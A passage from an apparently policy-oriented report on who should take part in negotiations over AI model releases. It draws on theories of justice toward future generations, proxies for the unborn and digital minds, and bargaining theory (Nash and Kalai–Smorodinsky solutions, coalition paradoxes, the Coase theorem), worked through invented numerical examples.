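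Pensions fit Gauthier's argument better. In a scheme that pays the old from the wages of the young, workers contribute because they expect the next generation to do the same for them. Brandstedt (2016), in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, accepts this account of existing schemes but doubts that it explains unfairness between generations more generally.

*Why We Need Future Generations* argues that the unborn benefit the living directly. Companies invest in research, and governments borrow, because they expect customers and taxpayers who don't exist yet. The Channel Tunnel cost £9.5 billion and employed more than 15,000 people, but the company behind it didn't pay a dividend until 2009, 15 years after construction ended. So the living have a selfish reason to make sure that there will be people after them who can pay, but less of one to treat those people fairly, since unborn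 customers can't take their business elsewhere.

### A contract behind a veil

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), tried to eliminate bargaining power. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, which hides their wealth, talents and generation. Tremmel (2013) points out that this is a choice rather than a negotiation, because people with the same information and interests have nothing to bargain over.

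The veil works less well between generations, because Rawls assumed that everyone behind it was alive at the same time. Suppose, with invented figures, that each generation produces 100, plus 2 for every unit the previous generation saved. If the people behind the veil save 10, they have 10 less for themselves and gain nothing in return, since they can't change whether earlier generations saved. Self-interested people would therefore save nothing, even without knowing when they live.

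Rawls first answered that the people behind the veil of ignorance should think of themselves as heads of families who care about their closest descendants. Brandstedt objects that most real parents care a great deal about their children and climate change is happening anyway, so a lack of care doesn't seem to be the problem.

Rawls later dropped this assumption and instead required people to choose a rate of saving that they would want all previous generations to have followed. In the example, a rule of saving 10 costs a generation 10 but brings it 20 from the previous one, which leaves it with 110 instead of 100. Only the first generation loses, because it saves without having inherited anything.

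*The Role of 'Previous Generations' in the Just Savings Principle* (2019) defends the change on the ground that earlier generations are more tangible than future ones. We know who they were, so the test avoids some of the trouble with non-identity. Brandstedt is more sceptical because he thinks the new condition requires people to have one particular desire and seems designed to solve a single problem. He would instead add the survival of what people value to Rawls's list of things everyone needs whatever their aims. A cancer researcher's work, for example, would lose much of its point if humanity were about to end. This gives living people a reason to care about the future, though mainly about a future that carries on their own projects.

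Tremmel notes that what a society saves for poor people in the future limits what it can redistribute to the poor today. *Just Savings and the Difference Principle* argues that saving conflicts with Rawls's rule that inequalities must benefit the worst off, and that the reasons for saving support a less egalitarian rule. A proxy who wins a concession for future people may therefore do so at the expense of poor people today, particularly if nobody in the negotiations represents them.

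Rawls's test could still help with AI. The parties to a release could ask what level of irreversible risk they would have wanted earlier generations to accept with nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, and then hold themselves to that level. They could do this without guessing the preferences of people in 2090. But the parties would be applying the test to themselves, and if they cheated, the test would give future people no power to stop them.

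A more ambitious contract would put every generation behind the veil together. Rawls rejected this because it would "stretch fantasy too far", and Brandstedt adds that each decision would mean some of the people represented never exist. Mogensen argues in *The good news about just saving* that philosophers must settle how to treat changes in population before they can work out how much a generation should save. In an invented example, one policy leads to 10 billion future people with a well-being of 80 each, and another to 50 billion with 40 each. Someone certain to exist prefers the first policy. Someone who might be any of 50 billion possible people has only a one-in-five chance of existing under the first policy. If not existing counts as 0, their expected well-being is 16 under the first policy and 40 under the second, so they prefer the second. The choice of policy depends on who is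 behind the veil, so the hypothetical contract faces the boundary problem again.

### Voice, sanctions and the six-actor procedure

Jamison borrows two terms from a 2023 book by Gosseries. Future people are *voiceless* because they can't say what they want. They are also *toothless* because they can neither appoint a representative nor punish one who lets them down. Other groups may have only one of these problems. A baby is voiceless today but will be able to vote against today's politicians if they are still in politics in 20 years. The hospital in Lisbon has a voice but no way to punish an American official. Careful research into people's interests may partly make up for their lack of a voice, but it doesn't give them the power to punish.

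Negotiators who care about the future may still attend to it last. In *Resolving Conflicts Between People and Over Time in the Transformation Toward Sustainability*, Majer, Barth and colleagues (2021) hypothesize that negotiators deal first with their present dispute with the other side, and only then with the conflict between their own present and future interests. They reason that settling the present dispute requires the other side's consent, whereas negotiators can sacrifice their own future interests without asking anyone. The hypothesis draws on earlier research, but the article doesn't test it.

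Jamison's answer to voicelessness is to give different jobs to six kinds of actor:

- *Policymakers*, such as governments, international organisations and large foundations.
- *Technical experts* on the subject itself.
- The *target population*, meaning those whom the decision affects most directly.
- *Laypeople*, meaning society as a whole.
- *Benevolent partisans*, who are close to someone voiceless, such as parents and carers.
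- *Agent-specific experts*, who study what a voiceless group needs or is likely to value.

Jamison would normally rely on partisans for decisions about one person, because they know that person well. He prefers agent-specific experts, who are more neutral, for legislation and long-term global decisions. For future generations, these experts would include forecasters, cultural historians and economists who study institutions. In talks about an AI release, they would join the security specialists, who know what the model can do but have no special knowledge of how people will live in 2090.

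Jamison also argues that letting in some of the affected groups isn't always better than letting in none. People who can speak will press their own interests, which may conflict with those of people who can't. If hospitals, unions and small firms all joined the talks on a release, they could agree to split the gains among themselves and leave the long-term risks to later generations.

His evidence that participation often disappoints comes from development economics. In Uganda, an early experiment found that community monitoring of clinics greatly improved health, but a larger replication found no effect. In Indonesia, inviting villagers to accountability meetings did little to reduce missing funds for local infrastructure, while a higher chance of a government audit reduced them sharply. In India, allocating farm infrastructure by data outperformed a referendum, which favoured large landowners,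 by 25%. These results are good reasons to want information and enforcement as well as meetings. They are weak evidence about agent-specific experts, because everyone concerned was alive and researchers could measure how they fared, whereas nobody can yet check a forecast of what people in 2090 will want.

The procedure also gives the experts no vote or veto. It specifies whom policymakers should listen to, but not who appoints the experts. In this report's terms, future people would have a proxy with the standing of a consulted group.

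### What existing proxies can do

Several governments have created offices or made promises on behalf of future people. Their powers differ a great deal.

| Arrangement | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh Future Generations Commissioner, under a 2015 law | Review how public bodies treat long-term interests and make recommendations, to which they must publish a response | Stop a decision |
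| Hungarian ombudsman for future generations, 2008–2011 | Investigate complaints, tell polluters to stop, and go to court | Survive a change in the law |
| Hungarian deputy ombudsman, since 2012 | Advise, and propose action to the general ombudsman | Take most formal steps alone |
| UN Declaration on Future Generations, 2024 | Commit governments politically to general principles | Bind a government, or cast a vote for anyone |

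Jamison describes the Welsh commissioner as having legal standing to comment on and challenge the decisions of public bodies. In practice, the challenge is a recommendation that a public body can reject for a good reason. Recommendations can still influence decisions. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway that the commissioner had opposed, although a public inquiry had recommended building it. Ministers also cited the cost, so it is hard to say how much her opposition mattered.

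The first Hungarian office came closest to having the power to block something, since it could ask a court to halt harmful activity. A new constitution then merged it into a general ombudsman's office, leaving a deputy with weaker powers, and the future people it represented could not defend it. The UN declaration created no office for them and only noted the Secretary-General's proposal for a special envoy.

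Germany's Constitutional Court went further than any of these offices in March 2021, when it ruled that the country's climate law violated fundamental rights because the emissions it allowed until 2030 would leave too few options afterwards. *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?* (Gosseries, 2021) discusses the ruling, which forced the legislature to act. Living people brought the case, and the court was protecting their own freedom later in life. People who aren't born yet benefited because their interests happened to coincide with those of the people who sued.

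### Who authorises a proxy, and with how much weight

If democratic legitimacy requires the consent of the people represented, no proxy for the unborn can have it. Gosseries accepts this. He also considers the argument that the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone subject to a law, solves the problem because we don't really rule future people. Only people alive at the time can enforce a law, and they can repeal ours. But he finds it strange that democracy should demand future people's consent before we regulate the colour of their ice cream, but not before we risk their existence. He concludes that the living should make decisions about the future democratically, and that we owe later people justice even though we can't give them a say.

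In *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, Beckman (2025) argues that a representative can sometimes be legitimate without authorisation. On the Blog of the APA, González-Ricoy lists three possible grounds for such legitimacy: a court or international body might accept someone as the representative, young people might stand in for the unborn because the two groups share some interests, or an independent expert might act as future people would in the same circumstances. Living people can also play the part of future people. In *The Promise of Future Design*, Masters and Ramakrishnan describe an exercise in which residents of the Japanese town of Yahaba put on robes and spoke for the people of 2060.

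The philosopher Anja Karnein worries that any of these proxies could pass off their own agenda as the wishes of future people, who can't contradict them. In AI negotiations, a developer can say that future patients need a quick release because it will bring cures sooner, and a critic can say that future citizens need a slow one. Present-day institutions therefore have to check the proxies, for instance by making them publish their reasoning, limiting their terms and keeping the other parties from controlling their budgets.

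The choice of proxy matters more when the proxy has more votes. Suppose 8 billion people are alive, another 792 billion will follow, and everyone has the same stake in a decision. Weighting votes by stakes, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose, would give the proxy 99% of the votes. Whoever appointed the proxy could then outvote everyone alive, while future people would gain no control. Gosseries warns more generally that once a theory of justice moves away from equality or from priority for the worst off, the huge number of future people can justify very large sacrifices in the present.

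People in 2200 have almost no stake in a one-month delay that has no lasting effects, but they have a large stake in a deployment that could fix who holds power for centuries. It therefore seems more sensible to give their proxy a limited power than a share of the votes. For example, if later generations could not reverse a decision, the proxy could delay it until an independent body had reviewed it. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since some patients may die in the meantime. But a proxy with this limited power can do less damage than one with 99% of the votes, and it doesn't need to know how many people it represents.

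### Digital minds

Similar questions arise about *digital minds*, meaning computer-based beings whose interests matter morally. Nobody knows whether any current AI system is one. Jamison says his procedure should eventually apply to digital minds.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. He had to decide whose wishes to extrapolate, a problem Baum calls standing, and chose humankind's. He included everybody partly so that no group would have a motive to fight over the design. That reason doesn't apply to beings that don't exist yet, because they can't fight. Digital minds would count only as far as better-informed humans wanted them to.

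In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider what happens if digital minds count morally. Digital minds might run faster than humans, cost less to support and get much more well-being from the same resources, so a rule that sent resources wherever they did the most good could leave humans with nothing. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a compromise might satisfy both sides almost completely, for example by giving digital minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. If total wealth grew a millionfold, the human share would still be 100 times everything humanity owns today. The compromise depends on growth on that scale and on humans being able to enforce their share.

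Digital minds are also easy to copy, so if each copy had a vote, whoever made the most copies would win. The developer would decide how many digital minds exist and could influence what they want, perhaps by making them content with very little. Unlike the unborn, an AI system can produce sentences about its own wishes, but its developer, who is already a party to the talks, trained it to produce them.

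## How bargaining theory says an added party changes the outcome

Each principle for choosing parties produces a different list of participants. Economists who study bargaining usually take the list as given and work out what those parties would agree to. Comparing the results for two lists that differ by one party shows how much that party gains from being included and who loses as a result.

### One release, with and without the public

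Suppose, again with invented figures, that a release is worth 100 to a developer and a government together and does 60 in harm to the public, mainly through attacks on hospitals. A safeguard that costs 30 would prevent all of the harm. The example treats the government as separate from the public because the officials in the talks have their own aims, such as getting the model before a rival country has anything similar.

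Assume too that the parties can pay one another. Nash's rule then splits equally whatever they gain over the disagreement point.

If the public has no part in the talks, the developer and the government have no reason to spend 30 on a safeguard that protects someone else. They release the model without it and gain 50 each, while the public loses 60. Together the three gain 40, but they would have gained 70 with the safeguard.

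If the public joins the talks but the developer and the government can still release the model when talks fail, the disagreement point is (50, 50, −60), in the order developer, government, public. Agreeing on the safeguard raises the total from 40 to 70, and the three parties share the extra 30 equally, which gives (60, 60, −50). This amounts to the public paying the other two 50 to install a safeguard that costs 30. The public gains only 10 from joining, and the developer and the government each gain the same amount.

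Even this small gain requires the public to have something to pay with, and a scattered group such as hospital patients has no common fund. Without payments, the developer and the government could each get 50 by leaving the safeguard out but only 35 by including it, so they would leave it out.

If the public can block the release, everyone gets nothing if the talks fail, so the disagreement point is (0, 0, 0). The three parties split the full 70 equally, getting 23.3 each. The developer and the government now bear the cost of the safeguard and also pay the public 23.3 for its consent.

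With payments, the parties, including the public, agree on the same safeguard and the same total whether or not the public can block. But the public gains 23.3 if it can block and loses 50 if it can't. The whole difference comes from the disagreement point, which is the set of fallbacks the parties get if they don't agree. If *n* parties with fallbacks *d*₁ to *d*ₙ share a total of *V*, party *i* gets *d*ᵢ + (*V* − Σ*d*)/*n*. The economist Ronald Coase made a related argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). If bargaining costs nothing, the parties will find the arrangement with the highest total whoever holds the legal right, but the right determines who has to pay whom.

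Giving the public a vote may help it no more than giving it a seat without one. If the developer and the government can together outvote the public, the public's fallback is still −60 unless it can win one of them over.

Liability could protect the public without making it a party. If the developer and the government had to pay for the harm, they would install the safeguard because it costs less than paying. They would keep 35 each, and the public would lose nothing. The public would be 50 better off than with a seat in talks it can't block, but 23.3 worse off than with a veto.

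| Arrangement | Developer | Government | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public excluded | 50 | 50 | −60 | 40 |
| Public admitted, but the others may release anyway | 60 | 60 | −50 | 70 |
| Public excluded, but the others must pay for harm | 35 | 35 | 0 | 70 |
| Public can block | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 70 |

Parties have a reason to misstate their fallbacks. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, notes that a party may exaggerate what it would get without a deal so that the other side concedes more. Suppose the public can't block, and the developer convinces the others that releasing the model without a deal would bring it 59 instead of 50. The developer then gets 66 from the deal instead of 60, and the government and the public each get 3 less.

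Threats work here as they do between two parties. If the public believes that failed talks would lead to a cruder release, with 90 in harm instead of 60, the result moves from (60, 60, −50) to (70, 70, −70). When parties choose their fallbacks as threats, Nash's rule can produce an outcome worse than the equilibrium in which everyone pursues their own ends, according to Treutlein's (2023) *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of cooperation between agents who can't communicate.

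### Splitting and merging the parties

Suppose the public can block the release but sends two delegations instead of one, one for hospitals and one for everyone else, and each can block on its own. Four parties now share 70 and get 17.5 each, so the public as a whole gets 35 instead of 23.3. The release and the harm are the same as before, so the gain comes entirely from the second veto.

Alternatively, the public could remain one party while the developer and the government merge into a single negotiating team. The two sides then split 70 equally and get 35 each. That leaves the developer and the government with 17.5 each, down from 23.3 when they bargained separately.

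People can do worse by bargaining as a group than by bargaining alone. The economist John Harsanyi described this *joint-bargaining paradox* in 1977. It seems odd because people usually form groups, such as trade unions, to get more. In *Bargaining and membership*, Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga report the economists Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues's explanation that people who bargain as one give up several "rights to talk" for a single right, which benefits those outside the group.

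*Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox* (Chae and Heidhues, 2001) leaves the paradox in place. It extends Nash's rule to groups by treating each group as an institution whose preferences combine those of its members. *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) gives the formula, which maximises the product of the terms (*x*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)^(1/*c*ᵢ), where *x*ᵢ is what person *i* gets, *d*ᵢ is that person's fallback and *c*ᵢ is the size of that person's group. If the developer and the government form a group of two, their gains each have an exponent of 1/2 and the public's gain has an exponent of 1, so the developer and the government gain 17.5 each and the public gains 35.

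The paradox therefore still occurs under a rule designed for groups. Bergantiños and colleagues prove that five other rules from the literature give the same answer in *pure bargaining*, where nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees.

Chae and Heidhues find that, outside pure bargaining, forming a group can benefit its members. Workers gain from bargaining as a union because they can strike together, while one worker staying at home does little harm to the firm. In the release example, suppose that neither half of the public can block release alone but that the two can block it together. If they bargain separately, the disagreement point is (50, 50, −30, −30) and each half ends up with −22.5, a joint loss of 45. If they unite, they jointly gain 23.3. Organising helps here because it creates a veto, whereas combining two existing vetoes would leave them with only one.

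*The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) reworks an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis in which two of three traders can gain or lose by bargaining as a unit against the third, depending on what the two can earn without the third. Each can earn 1 alone. If the two can earn 2.5 as a pair, bargaining as a unit raises their expected earnings from about 1.22 to 1.25 each. If poor information limits the pair to 2, which is no more than they earn separately, bargaining as a unit lowers their expected earnings from about 1.14 to 1.13 each.

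Two players on the same side of two independent markets can also gain bargaining power by merging, as Chae and Heidhues show in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*. Their main example is cable operators that negotiate with broadcasters in different areas. Governments that negotiate separately for access to AI models may be in a similar position. If so, they would have a reason to negotiate together, even if the paradox means that doing so would weaken them as co-parties to a single deal.

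### Weighting groups by size

Vidal-Puga's own repair lets people keep their right to talk when they join a group. In his model, each group picks a member at random to draft a proposal, which needs the other members' approval. One group's proposal is then chosen at random to go to the rest, with a chance proportional to the group's number of members. In an earlier version, every group had the same chance. After a rejection, either everyone tries again or the proposer drops out, along with the whole group if outsiders rejected the proposal.

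If the developer and the government merge under the repaired rule, their proposal goes forward two times in three and the public's one time in three. Together they can expect 46.7, or 23.3 each, the same as before they merged. The repair has limits when subgroups can achieve something on their own. In the published version of the paper, Vidal-Puga (2012) shows that the paradox disappears for *convex* games, in which a newcomer adds at least as much to a large group as to a smaller one inside it.

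Chae and Moulin (2010), in *Bargaining among groups*, describe a family of rules between and beyond these two. They show that a few conditions, including a form of consistency, require a group of *c* members to have bargaining power proportional to *c*^α, where α is a constant of zero or more. If α is 0, every group counts once and the merged team gets 35. If α is 1, power is proportional to size and the team gets 46.7. If α is 1/2, power is proportional to the square root of size and the team gets 41. Their conditions don't determine α, so how much a group's size should count has to be decided separately.

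Weighting by size could also give the public too much. If the public were a group of 1,000 people, and the developer and the government each counted as one, full weighting would give the public 69.86 of the 70. The developer would reply that it has thousands of employees and shareholders, and the dispute would shift from who should be a party to who counts as a member of each party.

Groups could also recruit members just to increase their size. Vidal-Puga accepts that, under his rule, a member who contributes nothing to the joint gain can still add to a group's power. He defends this by arguing that bargaining power depends on the circumstances in which people bargain. He considers the older approach, which counts each group once, a good guide when people can't choose their group, as with member states of a federation or countries negotiating tariffs. Weighting groups by size makes more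 sense for alliances that people form to bargain.

Whoever sets the number of seats therefore also divides the gains. A developer and a government that offer "civil society" one seat with a veto keep 46.7 between them, but only 35 if they offer two such seats. The developer would also gain by seating a subsidiary as a separate party with its own veto, because each of the four parties would get 17.5 and the developer would receive 35 through its two seats.

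These calculations assume that a group behaves like one person. *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (2023) drops that assumption and models a group whose members disagree about what they want and don't know how firm the other side is. All of them favour more aggressive offers than they would make alone, because they learn about the other side from its response, and this reduces their disagreement. More aggressive offers also make the talks more likely to fail. A coalition of unions and hospitals might therefore demand more than either would separately, for reasons that have little to do with the developer.

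The calculations also assume that either everyone agrees or nobody does. The game theorist Sergiu Hart notes in *Axiomatic Approaches to Coalitional Bargaining* that subgroups may matter once there are more than two parties. Ray and Vohra (2025) write that economists still lack a widely applicable account of how people divide a surplus when subgroups have options of their own.

### When the parties can't pay one another

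Many terms of a release can benefit one party without leaving less for the others, unlike money, which has to be divided. For example, if a developer removes a dangerous function, that protects a hospital in Lisbon without reducing the protection of a hospital in Boston.

Let *x* be the developer's gain, and let *a* and *b* be the protection that two publics receive, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that if the talks fail, a rival releases a similar model without safeguards, so the developer gets 0 and neither public has any protection. The feasible outcomes are those where *a* + *x* ≤ 1 and *b* + *x* ≤ 1. Each unit of protection reduces the developer's gain by one unit, but the same unit protects both publics. Nobody can make payments.

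Under these conditions, the Nash solution can differ from its best-known alternative, the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. This solution is based on the most each party could gain if the others got no more than their fallbacks. It gives every party the same fraction of its maximum gain, using the largest fraction that the feasible set allows.

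Kalai and Smorodinsky were responding to an oddity in Nash's rule, under which a party can get less after new options increase what is available to it. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, illustrate this with two parties who would get 0.7 each. New options then increase what is available to both, and no options are removed. Nash's rule now gives the first party 0.8 and the second only 0.65, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still gives each party 0.7.

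The two rules give the same split when only the first public is in the talks. Nash's rule maximises *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 1/2, so the developer and the public get 1/2 each. Each could get at most 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also gives them 1/2 each.

When the second public joins, Nash's rule maximises *x*(1 − *x*)², where *x* is the developer's gain and 1 − *x* is each public's gain. This product is 0.125 at *x* = 1/2 and peaks at about 0.148 at *x* = 1/3, so the developer's gain falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and each public gets 2/3. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the most each of the three could get is still 1, and the largest fraction of that maximum that all three can get at once is still 1/2. The second public therefore gets the same protection as the first, and the gains of the developer and the first public don't change.

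The terms move under Nash's rule because they depend on percentage changes in each party's gain. Starting from 1/2 each, moving 0.01 from the developer to protection reduces the developer's gain by 2% and raises each public's gain by 2%. The two publics' increases add up to 4%, so the move raises the product of the gains. The terms keep shifting until the developer's percentage loss equals the publics' combined percentage increase. This happens at *x* = 1/3, where moving another 0.01 would reduce the developer's gain by 3% and raise each public's by 1.5%.

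### Should numbers count?

When the second public joins, the first public gets 2/3 instead of 1/2, and only the developer loses. Nash's rule therefore violates *population monotonicity*, the requirement that no existing party gains when a new claimant joins and the resources stay the same. William Thomson and Terje Lensberg explain the reasoning in *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989). The existing parties recognise that the newcomer's claims are as legitimate as their own, and meeting those claims usually requires a sacrifice from someone. Out of solidarity, they should all share in that sacrifice, so none of them should gain.

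Thomson proved in 1983, in *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population*, that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that meets this requirement along with four others. The other four are that the parties shouldn't miss an agreement that would be better for all of them, that the units in which they measure their gains shouldn't matter, that their names shouldn't matter, and that small changes in the problem shouldn't cause jumps in the outcome.

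With three or more parties, this rule can be wasteful. In an example from Goel and Krishnaswamy's *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (2018), the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives three people 0.6 each because it requires equal fractions, even though the third could have 0.7 without making the others worse off. Goel and Krishnaswamy prefer a rule that first does as much as possible for the worst-off party, then for the next worst-off, and so on. It would give the third person 0.7, and it would still give everyone 1/2 in the release example.

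A more serious doubt is whether solidarity should apply to a developer at all. *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* (2017) describes solidarity as a principle for people who are not responsible for the change. That fits siblings who learn that they must share an inheritance with another heir, but it fits a developer less well, since the second public has a claim only because the release would endanger it. If the developer is responsible for the danger, making it bear the whole loss from adding the second public seems fair, and the first public's extra protection is a harmless side effect. But attackers share the responsibility, and a developer might say that it is no more to blame than the hospitals that failed to repair their software.

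Lensberg's own theorem, from *Stability and the Nash Solution* (1988), supports Nash's rule and relies on *consistency*. Suppose all the parties reach an agreement, and some then leave with their agreed gains guaranteed. A rule is consistent if the remaining parties, bargaining again by that rule with those guarantees in place, arrive at the terms they already had. Lensberg proved that Nash's rule is the only consistent rule whose outcome doesn't depend on the parties' names or the units used to measure their gains, and can't be improved for one party without making another worse off.

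In the release example, if the second public leaves with its 2/3 guaranteed, the developer can have at most 1/3. Nash's rule for the remaining two maximises *x*(1 − *x*), which rises until *x* = 1/2, so the developer gets the full 1/3 and the first public keeps its 2/3. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the second public would leave with 1/2 guaranteed. The developer could then get at most 1/2, while the first public could still get up to 1. Giving each the same fraction of its maximum results in 1/3 for the developer and 2/3 for the first public, instead of the 1/2 each had before. The first public would therefore have a reason to reopen the deal once the second had left.

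Consistency matters in practice because the parties to a long agreement rarely all stay involved. If a developer settled with hospitals in the spring, it would not want that settlement to change the terms it has with small firms in the autumn. Solidarity matters too, but no rule that meets the other conditions can satisfy both consistency and solidarity.

The two theorems differ on whether the number of publics affects the outcome. In this example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the developer 1/2 however many publics the safeguard would protect. Nash's rule gives the developer 1/(*n* + 1) with *n* publics, so each added public tightens the safeguard. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, defends a third rule, the *relative utilitarian* solution, which puts everyone's gains on a scale from 0 to 1 and picks the outcome with the highest sum. Here the sum is *x* + *n*(1 − *x*). With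 one public, every split gives the same sum, and with two or more, the sum is highest when the developer gets nothing.

| Developer's gain under | One public | Two publics | 99 publics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Nash | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/100 |
| Relative utilitarian | Any split | 0 | 0 |

Peitler argues that the other two rules are irrational. When an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people, both rules recommend tossing a coin. But a coin toss is only as good as the average of its two results, so an arbitrator who treats risk rationally can't think it better than both. The usual reply is that a toss gives each person a fair chance. Peitler answers that people may value being treated equally in public, but a secret toss would have no such value. Even if Peitler is right, the developer has no reason to sign under a rule that leaves it no better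 off than it would be if the talks failed.

None of the three rules takes into account how much each party has at stake. Their results don't depend on the units in which people measure their gains, so a hospital that could lose patients and a firm that could lose a day's work have the same weight once both are on a scale from 0 to 1. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal, by contrast, would weight them by what they stand to lose. Under Nash's rule, a party with a lot at stake gains influence only if someone divides it into several parties. The result in the table would be the same whether the 99 publics were 99 countries or 99 wards of one hospital.

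The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution avoids this problem in the example only because the publics share the same protection. When the parties have money to divide, as in the first example, it gives the same equal shares as Nash's rule, so a public that can block still raises its total from 23.3 to 35 by splitting in two. The number of seats therefore matters under both rules for compensation and shares of the profits, but only under Nash's rule for terms that protect everyone at once, such as a delay or a restricted function.

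### Sharing control when the parties disagree about the facts

In all these examples the parties agree about what a release would do, but real parties may disagree. A developer may think attackers will hardly use a model, while the hospitals may be almost certain that attackers will use it.

Critch imagines two nations that are considering deploying a very powerful AI system together, and asks how the system should balance their interests over time. He proves that when the parties have different beliefs, they can miss possible gains if they negotiate a fixed weight for each nation and have the system maximise the weighted sum of their gains.

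His example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. For each of them, a whole cake is worth 30, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that it will show a green one. An even split gives each of them 20. They could instead agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to the even split.

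A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this agreement. If the weights are close to equal, it always splits the cake, and both people expect 20. If they are far apart, it always gives the cake to the same person. If the weights are exactly on the boundary between these cases, it may do either, but one person always expects 20 or less.

Critch shows that if an agreement is *Pareto optimal*, meaning no other would be better for one party without being worse for another, the system must judge each party's gains by that party's own beliefs. It must also keep adjusting each party's weight, which is always proportional to the party's starting weight multiplied by the probability the party assigned to what the system has since observed. If Alice and Bob start out equal and the cake looks red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. The system then favours Alice's interests as well as her predictions.

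The same idea could help with a release. Suppose the developer puts the chance of a serious attack in the first month at 10%, and the hospitals put it at 90%. They could agree to use the hospitals' preferred safeguards from then on if an attack occurs, and the developer's if none does. Each side would think it had a 90% chance of getting the safeguards it prefers. If they valued the options as Alice and Bob value the cake, both would prefer this to a compromise, so their disagreement would make a deal easier to reach.

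The shift in weights is harder to accept when one side knows much more than the other. The developer has tested the model and may have kept the results private. Suppose the developer gives each of ten events a probability of 80%, the public gives each 60%, and all ten occur. If the two sides started with equal weights, the developer ends up with about 95% of the total weight. The public loses most of its influence because it was less well informed, even though its interests matter as much as before.

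Critch's theorem assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs and still disagree, which he says is unrealistic when one has seen evidence the other has not. He suggests that a party might give up some control in exchange for information. A public with a veto could instead ask for the test results before agreeing to anything.

The theorem also does not determine the starting weights. As Critch points out, a system that served one party and ignored the other would be Pareto optimal too. The parties have to bargain over the starting weights, and what each would get without a deal will influence the result. A group with no part in that bargain may start with a weight of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any probability. Hospitals in that position could predict every attack correctly and still have no influence on what the system does.

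## Vetoes, coalitions and side effects on outsiders

In the example of the developer, the government and the public, the public did best when it could block the release. That calculation assumed the three would agree. If hospitals, software firms, unions and a dozen governments could each block a release, they might never agree. A group that hoped to trade its consent for a safeguard would then get neither the safeguard nor the benefits of the model.

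Optimism usually rests on Coase's argument that parties who can bargain at no cost will find the arrangement with the highest total benefit, which economists call the *efficient* one. George Stigler named this the *Coase theorem*. As stated in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011), the theorem also requires clear, enforced property rights and complete information.

Economists disagree about the content of the Coase theorem, and some accept versions that others consider demonstrably false (Medema 2020). One dispute is about the number of parties. Coase's 1960 numerical examples had two, and adding a third can change the result.

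### Two factories and a laundry

In 1981, the economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen imagined two factories, A and B, whose smoke raises a laundry's costs. Working separately, A earns 3, B earns 8 and the laundry earns 24, in thousands of dollars per period. If two cooperate, A and B can earn 15 together, A and the laundry 31, and B and the laundry 36. Total earnings are highest if both factories close, because the laundry then earns 40 and can pay the factories from that.

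An agreement is in the *core* if no subgroup could do better by making its own deal. To be in the core, a division of the 40 must give A and B at least 15 between them, A and the laundry at least 31, and B and the laundry at least 36. These three minimums add up to 82 and count each firm twice, so the three firms together need at least 41. They have only 40, so the core is empty.

Suppose the firms agree on 4.75 for A, 9.75 for B and 25.5 for the laundry. B and the laundry have 35.25 between them but could earn 36 without A, so they leave and take 10 and 26. A is back to 3. A and B now have 13 between them but could earn 15 together, so A persuades B to switch. That leaves the laundry with 24 and a reason to approach A. The firms can keep changing partners indefinitely.

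Any two of the three firms gain 4 by cooperating, and all three together gain 5. If the three firms split the 5 equally, any two of them get a combined 3.33, which is less than the 4 they could get without the third.

Whether the cycle arises depends on who has the legal right. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009), in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, consider the case where the factories are liable for their smoke. The smoke costs the laundry 16, and the factories can earn at most 15 together, so they can't afford to buy the laundry's consent. They close, and the laundry earns 40. In the two-party version of Coase's argument, the legal right affects only who pays whom, but with three parties it can also affect whether they reach the best outcome.

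Coase accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. In his published reply, *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, he calculated what the firms would earn if they kept changing partners and always split the gain equally. Their average profits settle at about 4.33, 9.33 and 25.33. All three would know that they could earn more under the original agreement. Coase also pointed out that the cycle requires contracts that anyone can break at will. A normal contract could require a factory to pay the laundry $10,000 per period for reopening, and require the laundry to pay $20,000 to whichever factory it left out of a separate deal. Since B and the laundry would gain only $750 by leaving, they would stay.

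This reply works better for keeping an agreement than for reaching one, because two firms can still offer each other more until all three have signed the penalty clause. Guzzini and Palestrini reach a similar result by assuming instead that every broken agreement damages a firm's reputation and makes its next deal more expensive. If this cost is high enough, a three-way agreement lasts once the firms have made it, but they may not make one.

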